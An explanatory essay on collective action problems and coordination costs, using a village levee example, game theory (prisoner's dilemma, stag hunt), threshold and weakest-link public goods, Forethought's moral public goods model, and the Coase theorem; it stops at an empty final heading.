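# Coordination costs and the limits of collective action on large shared problems

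## Shared problems, free riding and coordination

*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly defines a collective action problem as a situation in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none did, but their conflicting interests may still leave them all with the worse result. Clean air, fish stocks and national defence all raise such problems. David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people can hardly do so, because the plan is too complicated to coordinate and each person looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Economists and political scientists began studying the subject seriously after the Second World War, especially once Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups fail more readily than small ones.

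A simple rule of thumb for judging a collective effort is to multiply the burden on each participant by the number of participants required. The larger the product, the less likely the effort is to succeed. The rule is reasonable, but two efforts with the same product can have very different results, for reasons visible even in a village.

### A levee for ten households

Suppose ten households live beside a river that floods, and no authority will build them a levee. Building one takes a week's labour from each of six households. A week's labour costs a household $1,000 in lost wages, and a finished levee saves each of the ten households $3,000 in damage, whether or not it helped.

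The group is the ten households that would benefit, so the group size (n) is 10. The number needed (m), also called the threshold, is 6. The cost per participant (c) is $1,000 here, but in general it includes everything a participant gives up, whether money, time, safety or freedom of action. A factory owner who agrees to pollute less may mostly give up freedom of action. The personal benefit (v) is the $3,000 that each household gains if the levee is built. By the rule of thumb, this is a $6,000 problem, and solving it is worth $30,000 to the village.

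The levee is a public good because nobody can exclude the households that stayed at home from its protection. Bagus's article *Wresting Land from the Sea* notes that dikes are a standard textbook example of a public good, but disputes the theory behind the example. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the temptation to free ride can do harm even if nobody actually does it. If all ten households wait for the others to build the levee, it doesn't get built.

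Here is what one household gains or loses, depending on how many of the other nine turn out.

| | Fewer than 5 others work | Exactly 5 others work | 6 or more others work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | −$1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Stay home** | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |

The household is pivotal only in the middle column, where its own action decides whether the project succeeds. In the other two columns its labour is wasted, and it would save $1,000 by staying home. If it cannot tell which column it is in, it should work only if the probability of being pivotal, times v, exceeds c, which with these figures means a probability above one third. If the household assumes that each of the other nine is equally likely to work or stay home, the probability that exactly five work, making it pivotal, is 126/512, or about 25 per cent. This is below one third, so the household stays home, and if the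 others reason the same way, the village floods.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls this pattern the voter's dilemma, in which one more vote is futile if few others on the same side vote and superfluous if many do. The outcome is stable, meaning no household would gain by changing its decision alone, if either no households work or exactly six do. But there are 210 ways to choose six households out of ten, and every household would rather be among the four that rest. Somebody has to go from door to door, explain the plan, negotiate who digs and check that they came. This work is the organising cost, which comes on top of the $6,000.

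### Temptation and doubt

The levee table combines two different motives for staying home. A household may hope that others will do the work without it, or it may fear that they will not do their part. Game theorists study each motive separately, in its own two-player game.

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the temptation to free ride. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In a levee version, two households start with 2 points each. A week's work by either household raises the bank a little, which gives each household 2 points but takes 3 from the one that did the work. The table shows the payoff to the household choosing the row; the neighbour faces the same choice.

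| Prisoner's dilemma | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 3 | 1 |
| **Stay home** | 4 | 2 |

Staying home is better by one point in either column. Both households therefore stay home and get 2, where they could have had 3.

The stag hunt isolates the fear that others will not do their part. It is named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. In the levee version, each of the two households must build its own half of the bank, and half a bank is useless. Building a half now takes 1 point from a household, and a finished levee gives each household 2.

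| Stag hunt | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 3 | 1 |
| **Stay home** | 2 | 2 |

The payoffs in both tables come from Skyrms (2007), who used them in *Evolution and the Social Contract* to compare the games. The tables differ only in the payoff for staying home while a neighbour works, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. Skyrms illustrated the difference with rowing boats. Two men who sit side by side with one oar each are in a stag hunt, because a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each man has a pair of oars and both are so tired that each would rather not row whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

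In the stag hunt, each household prefers to work if its neighbour will, so neither wants to free ride, but each must be sure enough that the other will work. If p is the probability that the neighbour works, a household expects a payoff of 1 + 2p from working and gets 2 for certain if it doesn't, so p must exceed one half. More generally, p must exceed c/v, the ratio of cost to benefit, so a household needs more confidence as the cost approaches the benefit. This is the same condition as in the village levee, because here a household is pivotal exactly when its neighbour works. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gave a hare the value 3, a share of the stag 4 and a lone stag hunter nothing. With those payoffs, a hunter needs to be 75 per cent sure of his partner to hunt stag, and will hunt hare if he thinks the odds are even.

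This gets worse as the group grows. If ten households must all build, at the same cost and benefit as in the stag hunt table, and they decide independently, each needs to believe that every other household is about 93 per cent likely to build. For Hume's group of a thousand, the figure is 99.93 per cent.

In an assurance problem, each member will act if sure that enough others will, but not otherwise. Suppose my neighbour will work only if she expects me to. I must then know that she is willing and that she knows I am willing, and she must know that I know it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

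### Why one remedy does not fit both

Talk can be enough to secure cooperation in the stag hunt. If the neighbour says she will build, and the household believes her, it has every reason to build too. Their agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that both keep it without an outside authority to compel them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a household that is certain its neighbour will work still gets 4 by not working and only 3 by working. It also has little reason to believe her promise, since she would gain by breaking it. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment that covered both games, broadly supports this. Messages helped players more than seeing past actions did when the payoffs made the messages believable, and less when they did not.

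A fine that stops free riding can still leave a coordination problem. Suppose the village fines any household 2 points for idling while its neighbour works. The 4 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes a 2, which makes the payoffs identical to those in the stag hunt. A household no longer gains by idling while its neighbour works, but it may still stay home because it doubts that its neighbour will work. Shame can have the same effect as the fine if people feel enough of it, so which game the neighbours are playing depends partly on what they think of one another. A fine of more than 1 point on every household that stays home, whatever its neighbour does, would solve both problems, but it requires an authority with the power to punish people even when they stay home out of a reasonable fear that their neighbour will do the same.

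Repeated dealings also solve only part of the problem. Skyrms supposed that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60 per cent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Two players who each cooperate until the other cheats earn 3 points a round, or 7.5 in total. A player who always defects against such a partner earns 4 points once and then 2 a round, or 7 in total, and so does worse than by cooperating. But two constant defectors earn 5 each, and a cooperator who meets one gets only 4. This is a stag hunt again, and a player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate before cooperation is the better choice. Critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore object to using the prisoner's dilemma to model the problem of cooperation, because cooperation is not a stable outcome in a true prisoner's dilemma and the problem would have no solution.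 They are right about the one-shot game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the stag hunt might be a better model where cooperation is difficult but still possible. Whether real problems fit that description has to be determined case by case.

*A taxonomy of coordination problems*, a forum post, recommends punishing defection in prisoner's dilemmas and building initial support in stag hunts. It even allows for lying about how confident one is that others will follow through, which is odd advice when trust is scarce. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too, is a sounder approach. In the village of ten, a household that signs such a pledge cannot waste its week on a levee that is never built. But it would still prefer that six other households sign so that it doesn't have to. The pledge removes the risk of wasted work in the left-hand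 column of the first table, but not the incentive to free ride in the right-hand column.

Pledges and reassurance will not persuade a household on high ground that expects to save only $500, because it would lose by working even if its work decided the outcome. Its neighbours can still persuade it with a side payment, a transfer from those who gain much to those who would otherwise lose by taking part.

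### Three ways for efforts to add up

A levee that needs any six of ten households to contribute (m = 6, n = 10) is one kind of shared problem among several. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what individuals produce, and that other rules matter in practice. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the members' contributions and X the amount that everyone enjoys. Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. In a weakest-link problem, X is the smallest contribution, so all members must act (m = n). In a best-shot problem, X is the largest contribution, so one sufficiently able member can solve the problem for all (m = 1).

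Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way, into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short Resources commentary from the same period, gives an example of each.

Climate change follows the sum rule because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. At the time of the commentary, even the United States and China each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could return from any country that still harboured it. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem. One successful mission would protect everybody, and a single country threatened with extinction would have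 enough reason to pay for it alone.

The commentary ranks climate change as the hardest of these goods to supply and treats the asteroid as a case where cooperation is unnecessary. Hirshleifer's result looks like the reverse, since he found that the shortfall in a public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. Both can be right. Almost every country would free ride on an asteroid mission, but this would do no harm because the mission is worth more to one large country than its whole cost. If the danger were small enough that the mission cost more than it was worth to any one country, though far less than it was worth to all of them together, no country would launch it.

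Laboratory evidence favours Hirshleifer on free riding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. However, their subjects moved in sequence, and a player who can see what the other has done needs no assurance that the other will contribute. This matters because a two-person weakest-link problem is a stag hunt, which is much harder for large groups whose members must choose at the same time.

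Hirshleifer's own illustration was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea dyke and the lowest stretch determines when everyone floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objected that an islander can wall off his own land. If two owners split a square island in half, each has a coastline two sides long, and one can protect himself by adding a third wall down the middle. Together they then build five lengths of wall, where a common dyke would have taken four. The objection is a good one, and it applies beyond islands. Before smallpox was eradicated, a rich country could build the equivalent of the inner wall by vaccinating its people indefinitely, though the vaccine was costly and carried dangers. Private protection of this kind frees a member from depending on the weakest link, but it requires extra resources and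 may also weaken that member's interest in helping the others.

### Coordination without an organiser

In *Coordination in the History of Economics*, Klein and Orsborn distinguish two meanings that economists have given to coordination: the arrangement of many activities into a satisfactory whole, and the meshing of one person's actions with another's, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. Either can happen with or without direction. Coordination is spontaneous when many actors adjust to one another with no organiser, contract or authority. Markets and languages show that this can work on an enormous scale. Thousands of strangers contribute to a labourer's woollen coat, in Adam Smith's example, and English developed without a committee to design it.

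In both cases, each person benefits immediately from adjusting. The shepherd earns money from his wool even if he has never thought about coats, and a newcomer who learns the local word for bread can use it to get bread. But the first household to start digging a levee is $1,000 worse off until five more join it.

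## Cost per participant times number needed

Somebody has to bear that first $1,000 loss, and others have to follow. Their combined loss is the total cost, m × c. In its strongest form, the rule of thumb holds that only this total matters, not the individual values of m and c.

A higher cost per participant puts off members who are poor or only mildly interested. When more participants are needed, more people must hear of the plan and agree to it, and any of them may refuse. In a simple model, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of cost and number. Suppose an effort needs m particular people, and each refuses with a small probability kc, proportional to the cost c and independent of what the others do. The probability that all of them accept is (1 − kc)ᵐ, which is close to e^(−kmc). If each dollar asked adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of refusal,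 fifty people asked for $20 each all accept 36 per cent of the time, and ten people asked for $100 each all accept 35 per cent of the time. Doubling either the number or the cost lowers both figures to between 11 and 13 per cent.

The model depends on two assumptions that are false for most shared problems: that nobody can replace a person who refuses, and that willingness to participate declines smoothly with cost, regardless of what the person stands to gain.

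### A frontier between breadth and depth

Ben Harack graphed the same trade-off for states in *The cooperation possibility frontier*, an August 2018 post on Vision of Earth that tried to explain why countries do not cooperate more. The horizontal axis is breadth, the share of actors who must cooperate. The vertical axis is depth, which covers the money and independence each actor gives up and the delays it accepts by working through common procedures. For states, depth is mostly a matter of sovereignty. The frontier slopes down from left to right, and problems beyond it are out of reach. Harack borrowed the name from economics, where the production possibility frontier shows how much an economy can make from given resources.

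Harack put defence against asteroids in the lower left corner, because one space-faring nation could provide it without significant spending or loss of sovereignty. Protecting the ozone layer needed almost every nation, but the Montreal Protocol required little of each. Creating the United Nations and preventing war between great powers both require a significant number of nations to cooperate fairly deeply. Harack also plotted a sovereign world government, a hypothetical goal that would take final legal authority away from every state. In his account, the frontier has moved outward since the middle of the twentieth century, but there is no guarantee that this will continue.

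Harack claims only that the frontier slopes downward, as negotiators find when they must make a treaty milder to attract more signatories. This is a weaker claim than the product rule, under which the frontier would be a hyperbola, and getting a tenth of all states to give up ten units of sovereignty each would be exactly as hard as getting every state to give up one. Harack lists the frontier's detailed shape as an open question, along with whether the same frontier holds for different subjects. He also placed the problems by judgement, without measuring either axis.

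Harack's picture treats breadth as the share of actors needed, whereas the product rule uses the number. The distinction makes no difference for a fixed set of about two hundred countries, but in general it does. If a project needs a hundred volunteers, a village of a thousand has nine hundred other people who could replace a dropout, while a village of a hundred has none. It also matters who counts as an actor. *Cooperate or perish*, Harack's earlier Vision of Earth post on the same theme, first says that every country must help to avert a weakest-link risk such as biological weapons research, but later says that every major player must, which could be far fewer.

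Neither axis shows what the participants gain, though it is the gain that would lead a single country to pay for an asteroid mission.

### One bill, several ways to pay it

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and would bring a thousand people $50 each. The total benefit is $50,000, so the group comes out $30,000 ahead no matter who pays. The group could raise the money in three ways.

| Plan | Bill (m × c) | Result for each payer | Result for everyone else |
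|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person pays $20,000 | $20,000 | −$19,950 | $50 |
| 100 people pay $200 each | $20,000 | −$150 | $50 |
| 1,000 people pay $20 each | $20,000 | $30 | nobody is left |

The product is the same in every row, but the plans face different obstacles. Nobody will pay $20,000, or even $200, for a benefit worth $50 unless others make up the loss. With a single payer, the other 999 people would have to contribute $19,950, or about $19.97 each. With a hundred payers, the remaining 900 would have to contribute $15,000, or about $16.67 each. Spreading the side payments evenly makes both plans similar to the last one, in which everybody gives about $20. Even if only one person signs the cheque, the organiser still has to collect from others. Not everyone has to contribute, but at least 400 people must bear some of the cost if nobody is to end up worse off, because 400 × $50 = $20,000.

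When all thousand pay $20, nobody needs compensation. But the plan fails if even one person refuses, because it is then $20 short. If the organiser cannot refund the money, paying makes sense only for someone who thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance ($20/$50) that all 999 others will pay. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 99.91 per cent likely to pay.

Asking fewer people to pay can make this more fragile, because the smaller margin for each payer can outweigh the benefit of relying on fewer people. Suppose the organiser names 500 payers and asks each for $40. They still gain $10 apiece, but each must now be more than 80 per cent sure that the other 499 will pay, which requires every one of them to be about 99.96 per cent reliable.

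The organiser could instead ask all thousand for $25 and need any 800 of them to pay. The product is still $20,000, and the plan still works if 200 people refuse, but each person now has a reason to be one of the 200. Her $25 decides the outcome only if exactly 799 others pay. If the others choose independently, each with the same probability of paying, the chance of this never exceeds about 3 per cent. It would have to exceed 50 per cent for paying to be worthwhile to her.

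### What has to be true besides a small bill

The total cost must be less than the total benefit (mc < nv). Each participant must also gain, so c must be less than v unless someone compensates her. She must also expect enough others to act. If contributions are not refundable, the probability that her contribution is pivotal, multiplied by v, must exceed c, as in the levee household's case.

Each of these conditions is stricter than the one before. Since m cannot exceed n, any project with c < v also satisfies mc < nv. And since no probability exceeds one, nobody can meet the requirement about expectations unless c < v. The product mc appears only in the loosest condition, where it matters only relative to nv. A total cost of $20,000 is worth paying if a thousand people gain $50 each, but not if they gain $10 each.

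Comparing mc with nv shows whether side payments could work. When c exceeds v, the participants together lose m(c − v), while everyone else gains (n − m)v. The gains exceed the losses exactly when mc < nv. A bargain is then possible, but economists have proved that a large group may still fail to reach one.

Experiments on threshold public goods support comparing the total cost with the total benefit. These goods are provided only if contributions reach a fixed total, such as the £40 million needed for a university music centre. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) explains that success and failure can both be stable, as with the levee, and that splitting the cost equally is the natural way to succeed. Experimental groups still typically succeed only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. In the studies the paper reviews,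 success was more common when the "step return", which is the total benefit, nv, divided by the total cost, was higher. The step return for the $20,000 project is 2.5.

The step return leaves out how much money people have, so Alberti and Cartwright held it constant and varied how much each player received. They assigned 120 people to groups of five, which played for 25 rounds. Groups did relatively well when players had plenty to spare, but also when they had so little that nearly everyone had to give most of it. Groups struggled most in between, where contributing was a real sacrifice but no single person was critical to success. Each set of conditions had only four or five groups. Players also got their money back when their group fell short. Without refunds, a game in which everybody must give everything is close to a weakest-link problem, where Alberti and Cartwright expect coordination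 to fail.

People may also disagree over who should contribute what. In one game in Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, two players received 24 points each per round and won 20 each if they contributed 24 between them. Neither would contribute all 24 alone, but any split from 4 and 20 to 20 and 4 leaves both at least as well off as failure, and 12 each is an obvious choice. In another version, one player received 36 points and the other 12, so an equal split took everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer player had. The target, the prize and the number of players stayed the same, yet across their threshold games Wang and colleagues found that unequal incomes lowered total earnings. They suggest that inequality gives players different ideas of which split is fair. The result deserves some weight because the study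 had more than 1,600 participants, although the groups had only two or four members.

### More people to share the bill

A larger group can make a project feasible. If only 300 people would each gain $50 from the $20,000 project, the total benefit would be $15,000 and they would be right to drop it. With 400 beneficiaries, the project breaks even. With a thousand, the equal share is $20, and with ten thousand it is $2. If everybody pays, m grows with the group and the product stays at $20,000, while each person's share falls from more than the $50 benefit to a small fraction of it.

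Some shared goods cost the same no matter how many people benefit. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, gave a bridge as the classic case. Lobbying for a tax loophole may likewise cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. When the cost is fixed, an equal share falls as the group grows, but it never falls if each new member adds as much to the total as earlier members did. Oliver and Marwell argued that for goods with a fixed cost, the obstacle to collective action is the high cost of the good, not the number of people who share in it.

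Oliver and Marwell also showed that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose the users of a computer facility want a $125 software package, and the average user would give $5. If all users are alike, it takes 25 of them to buy the package, whatever the size of the facility. If some would give much more than others, a larger facility will have more big contributors. Oliver and Marwell calculated that if willingness to give is moderately skewed, the package needs at least 15 contributors among 100 users, 9 among 1,000 and 7 among 10,000.

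The total cost is $125 in every case, so the product rule gives the same result for all of them, even though it is easier to get seven people to agree than fifteen. These numbers of people are minimums, which assume that the organiser finds exactly the most generous users. Picking seven people out of ten thousand may be harder than recruiting fifteen out of a hundred, unless the seven already know each other. Oliver and Marwell think they often do, because very wealthy people tend to know each other and political activists join the same organisations.

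### Goods that billions of people value a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) takes the advantage of numbers much further. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term future, traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did.

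The essay's model has ten billion people who share $100 trillion equally, or $10,000 each. They can buy basics such as food and shelter, a private luxury that only the buyer values, or a shared good that everyone values slightly. The setting is a distant future of great wealth, in which the luxury might be simulations of oneself and the shared good might be new civilisations full of happy people. If a person spends x on basics and y on the luxury, and everyone together spends g on the shared good, that person's utility is

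u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

A dollar of luxury is worth 0.025 to its buyer, five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, which is worth 5 × 10⁻¹². Someone acting alone therefore never buys the shared good. She spends $400 on basics, after which another dollar of basics is worth less to her than a dollar of luxury, and spends the other $9,600 on luxury.

Suppose all ten billion people agree to match each other's spending on the shared good. Each dollar she gives becomes part of a ten-billion-dollar purchase, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of luxury. She cuts her spending on basics to $100 and gives the remaining $9,900.

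| | Basics | Private luxury | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If ten billion people coordinate to give $9,900 each, every person's utility rises from 260 to 505. By the product rule, this effort should be about as hopeless as any could be, yet the huge number of contributors makes it worth joining. If m people each give a dollar, the result is worth m × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each of them, which exceeds the 0.025 they would get from keeping the dollar only when m is above five billion. With four billion contributors, they would all do better to keep their money. The number needed here depends on people's preferences, whereas a levee needs a certain number of workers for physical reasons. Forethought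 thinks it quite plausible that people value keeping a dollar a few thousand or a few million times as much as one contributed dollar, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion.

Joining a bigger coalition is not always better. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as the good that everyone shares. If she has a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion people, a matched dollar is worth ten times as much by her values when she coordinates with them as when she coordinates with everyone.

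Forethought's model assumes that neither the luxury nor the shared good ever loses its appeal as people buy more of it, but Forethought is "massively uncertain" whether people's long-run preferences will look like that. If people devote a fixed share of their income to shared goods whatever the price, a matching agreement changes nothing. Forethought sees signs of this today, since people rarely give much more when they learn that charities are more effective than they had thought. If the appeal of private spending fades, dividing wealth among people who cannot coordinate may even reduce spending on shared goods, because one very rich person runs out of private wants sooner than many people sharing the same wealth would. In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading wealth more widely sometimes did.

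They are also sceptical that people would fund such goods voluntarily. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to free ride, but one irrational refusal or misjudged preference is enough to void it. Lowering the threshold brings the temptation back. Forethought modelled a thousand people who may each pledge $1 towards a good worth $9 to each of them, with pledges binding only if at least 900 sign. If everyone signs with the same probability, the stable probability is about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. Exactly 900 signatures would also be stable, like exactly six workers on the levee, but strangers who choose simultaneously cannot settle which 100 people will not sign. In a population of 100 million, the contract almost never takes effect, even in a case where each person would pay $1 for a benefit of $900.

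Better technology might not help, because a person who expects such a deal could change her values so that she no longer cares about the good, and the organiser would then leave her out of the bill. The authors have spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, and they accept that one of these may work. For now they prefer that a government tax people to fund goods that voters have approved. Taxpayers do not have to guess whether enough others will pay, but some will pay for goods they do not value at all.

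## How organising costs grow with the group

A pledge drive and a tax both need somebody to run them. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) listed the work behind even an ordinary bargain: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everybody keeps to it. He thought this work often costs enough to prevent deals that people would otherwise make.

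In the levee village, the organiser does much of this work, but the others must still answer the door and attend the meeting. A household that digs therefore gives up $1,000 in wages plus the time spent on organising, so c is more than $1,000. If meetings and disputes cost each of the six diggers another $2,000, none of them would gain from the levee.

### Everyone to everyone, or through a centre

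Organising costs can grow much faster than the group. If every member must talk to every other, a group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 conversations, because each person has n − 1 conversations and each conversation involves two people. Ten people need 45 conversations and a thousand need 499,500. If a $20,000 project is worth $50 to each of a thousand people, each has a net gain of $30 after paying a $20 share. At ten minutes per conversation, each person would spend more than 166 hours talking to secure that gain.

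An outside organiser who speaks to each member once needs only a thousand conversations. At $20 an hour, each ten-minute conversation costs about $3.33 for the organiser's time and the same for the member's, so the project is still well worth doing.

Raymond Arnold has roughly estimated how much a message must shrink as its audience grows. Someone who talks to a colleague for three hours every workday can convey about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read a few books, a hundred might all read several blog posts, and a thousand might all read one post. Someone trying to coordinate thousands of people can convey only about five words to them.

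Arnold admits to making up the numbers, and later widened the estimate to between two and seven words, on the theory that a message shrinks until a half-attentive person can hold it in working memory and pass it on. His only supporting evidence is that careful articles in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, turned into slogans that members then misread. This is a plausible account of how slogans arise, but it doesn't establish a limit. One critic replied that millions of people have read the Harry Potter books, and another that at least a thousand effective altruists have a book's worth of reading in common. Millions of people also fill in tax forms longer than five words, though partly because they could be fined if they don't.

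A central organiser has less to communicate if it treats people alike. John Wentworth observed in *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* that people in large organisations learn what lawyers or developers do, rather than what John or Allan does. This makes everyone's role more rigid. Coase similarly noted that governments' general rules apply to some cases they clearly do not fit. An order that every household must send one person to dig for a week is easy to announce, but it is much harder on a widow with a bad back than on a couple with three grown sons.

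Members must also trust a central decision-maker. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book on constitutions, that a group reaches decisions with the least effort when one person makes them all. But it would be irrational for members to hand important decisions to someone who might use that power to harm them.

### Discussion on Wikipedia and GitHub

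Online collaborations leave a record of how much their members talk. Romero, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (*Coordination and Efficiency in Decentralized Collaboration*, 2015) studied about 3.4 million Wikipedia articles, each with a discussion page where editors plan and argue, and about 300,000 software projects on GitHub. To compare teams at the same stage, they looked at the first 100 edits to an article by people who also used its discussion page. They counted how many people made those edits and how many discussion edits had been made by then. They split about 13,000 articles into groups at the median number of editors and the median final length. The table gives the median number of discussion edits in each group.

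| | Fewer editors | More editors |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer articles** | 7 (2.0 per editor) | 32 (2.5 per editor) |
| **Shorter articles** | 8 (2.5 per editor) | 37 (3.08 per editor) |

Articles with more editors had over four times as much discussion, but only about a quarter more per editor. If every editor had been talking to every other, discussion per editor would have grown at least as fast as the number of editors. It probably grew more slowly because editors share a discussion page, where each can post once for all the others to read. However, the figures count posts, not the hours spent reading them, which could have grown much faster. Contentious subjects may also attract both more editors and more argument, in which case the larger number of editors did not cause the extra discussion. GitHub projects showed a similar pattern.

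Featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors choose as their best, had more discussion than other articles with a similar number of edits, so discussion was not simply wasted effort. Romero and colleagues also modelled when coordination is worthwhile. Each user has two moves and can either use one to find an unfinished part of the project and the other to finish it, or work on two parts at random. In the harshest version, where working on a finished part undoes it, ten users facing a thousand parts finish ten by coordinating and nearly twenty by working at random. If there are only ten parts, they finish all ten by coordinating and about five by working at random.

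### When the right people never meet

In the forum post *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, Wentworth argued that coordination usually fails because the right people do not know about each other, have no way to communicate or use different language for the same things. By his account, the army and the marines had incompatible radios during the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, so an army officer who needed the marines had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg. Similarly, a small firm that makes doilies may have plenty of willing customers but no way to identify them. Better search engines, and perhaps AI tools, might help the firm find them, but giving somebody the power to issue orders would not.

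Wentworth chose these examples to illustrate the claim, so they show that such failures happen but not that they are typical. A commenter made this objection and added that disagreement and distrust often cause the lack of information. Wentworth replied that information problems would be expected to multiply as people deal with more strangers, and that most coordination problems would disappear if the right two or three people spent a day talking in a room.

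He also offered the high pay of managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers as evidence that coordination is scarce. Coordination may well be scarce, but bankers earn money by bargaining as well as by introducing people, and another commenter suggested that such work might pay well because it is risky and unpleasant. High pay is therefore weak evidence that information is what is missing. The levee's ten households already know each other, and even after a full day in a room together, each would still prefer to be one of the four that rest.

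### If bargaining cost nothing

Coase's article is best known for asking what would happen if people could bargain for free. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he chooses the same herd. Bargaining leads to the most valuable use of the land under either rule, and the law determines who pays whom.

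Economists call this the Coase theorem, though Medema (2020) notes that some accept versions of it that others consider demonstrably false. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that textbooks disagree about its use for environmental problems, and that six treat it as a curiosity of little practical value. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. He thought that when smoke bothers thousands of people, government regulation may be cheaper than a bargain, and doing nothing may be cheaper than either.

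Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson doubted the Coase theorem even if bargaining and enforcement were free. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (circulated in 1997, published in 2000), they argued that people first decide whether to take part in voluntary bargaining, and then only the participants bargain.

Suppose a contractor offers to build the levee for $10,000, and the households that attend a meeting split the bill equally. The levee is worth $3,000 to each household, so any group of four or more gains by building it. If all ten attend, each pays $1,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. But a household that skips the meeting comes out $3,000 ahead, because the other nine will build the levee anyway. Households have the same incentive to skip until only four attend. Each of those four gains $500, but none can leave without losing the levee.

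An outcome in which exactly four attend is stable and efficient, but the households have no obvious way to decide which four. If they all attend with the same probability, the only stable probability above zero is about 13 per cent, and enough of them turn up only 3 per cent of the time. If attending takes even $7 worth of time, no such probability exists, and the only stable outcome in which all ten behave alike is that nobody attends. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their own model that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one. They outlined a form of coercion that would restore the efficient outcome.

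*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) uses the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. The example answers two objections that defenders of Coase can raise, that nobody has a clear property right in a good open to all, and that it is unclear why the players could not settle on an efficient outcome when one exists. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. If one family refuses to take part, the other does best to buy the poorer cable and sell access to it for 10. The buyer then gains 5 and the family that refused gains 10. Each family would therefore rather wait for the other to buy, and if both wait, neither gets electricity.

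The example assumes that a family that refuses to take part cannot make its own offer in the meantime, which Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is debatable. In a later model, presented in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they found that two parties always reach an efficient bargain, even if participation is voluntary, but that three or more may not. The objection to Coase is therefore most convincing for groups.

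*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment with Dixit and Olson's two-stage game. Groups fell short of the efficient outcome implied by the Coase theorem, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help. The results were less encouraging in another experiment, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, where few players joined a coalition that had to serve its members' full joint interest.

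### How many should have to agree

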